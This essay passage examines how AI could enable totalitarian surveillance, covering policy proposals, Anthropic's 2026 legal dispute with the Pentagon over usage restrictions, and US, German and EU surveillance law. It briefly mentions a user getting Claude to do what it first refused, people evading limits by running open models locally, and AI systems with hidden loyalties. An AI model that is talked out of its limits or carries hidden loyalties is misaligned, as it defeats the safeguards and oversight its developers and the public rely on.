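Caplan and 80,000 Hours make different proposals because they fear different things. Caplan wants to protect individual liberties, publicize the history of totalitarian regimes and keep countries from merging into larger unions. 80,000 Hours accepts that political union carries a risk of totalitarianism, but thinks the world may need closer cooperation against dangers such as engineered pandemics. It favours work on forms of surveillance compatible with privacy and public oversight.

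Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse and to audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to slow the loss of human influence, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

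A developer can also forbid its customers to use a model for mass surveillance. Automation removes officials who might have refused an order, but in principle the model can refuse instead. However, at least one user has got Claude to do what it first refused, and others have avoided such limits by running open models on their own computers.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one of these restrictions led to a legal dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.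 On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that the department's use of Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government had retaliated against speech that the constitution protects (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). Under the ruling, the Department of Defense could still choose another supplier,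 but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid its own contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that balancing the competing risks was a matter for the president and the defense secretary.

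In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The department demanded only lawful uses, so the dispute is not evidence that it planned to spy on Americans. The dispute does show that a developer's restrictions can obstruct a government, and that the government may respond by excluding the developer. Neither court required the department to keep buying a model with such restrictions. A developer's ban on mass surveillance therefore protects people only if every capable supplier adopts it or the law contains the same ban. Anthropic's term also covered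 only Americans, so it did not protect people in other countries.

#### What the law allows

If governments insist on "any lawful use", only the law limits surveillance. American law restricts the collection of some records more clearly than their analysis. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The ruling did not address location data that agencies buy from commercial brokers, or software analysis of records the government already holds.

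German law comes closer to limiting analysis itself, because a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling lets police search combined databases only when there is a specific danger. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. But the act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for national security, and many governments would describe a search for organized opposition as national security.
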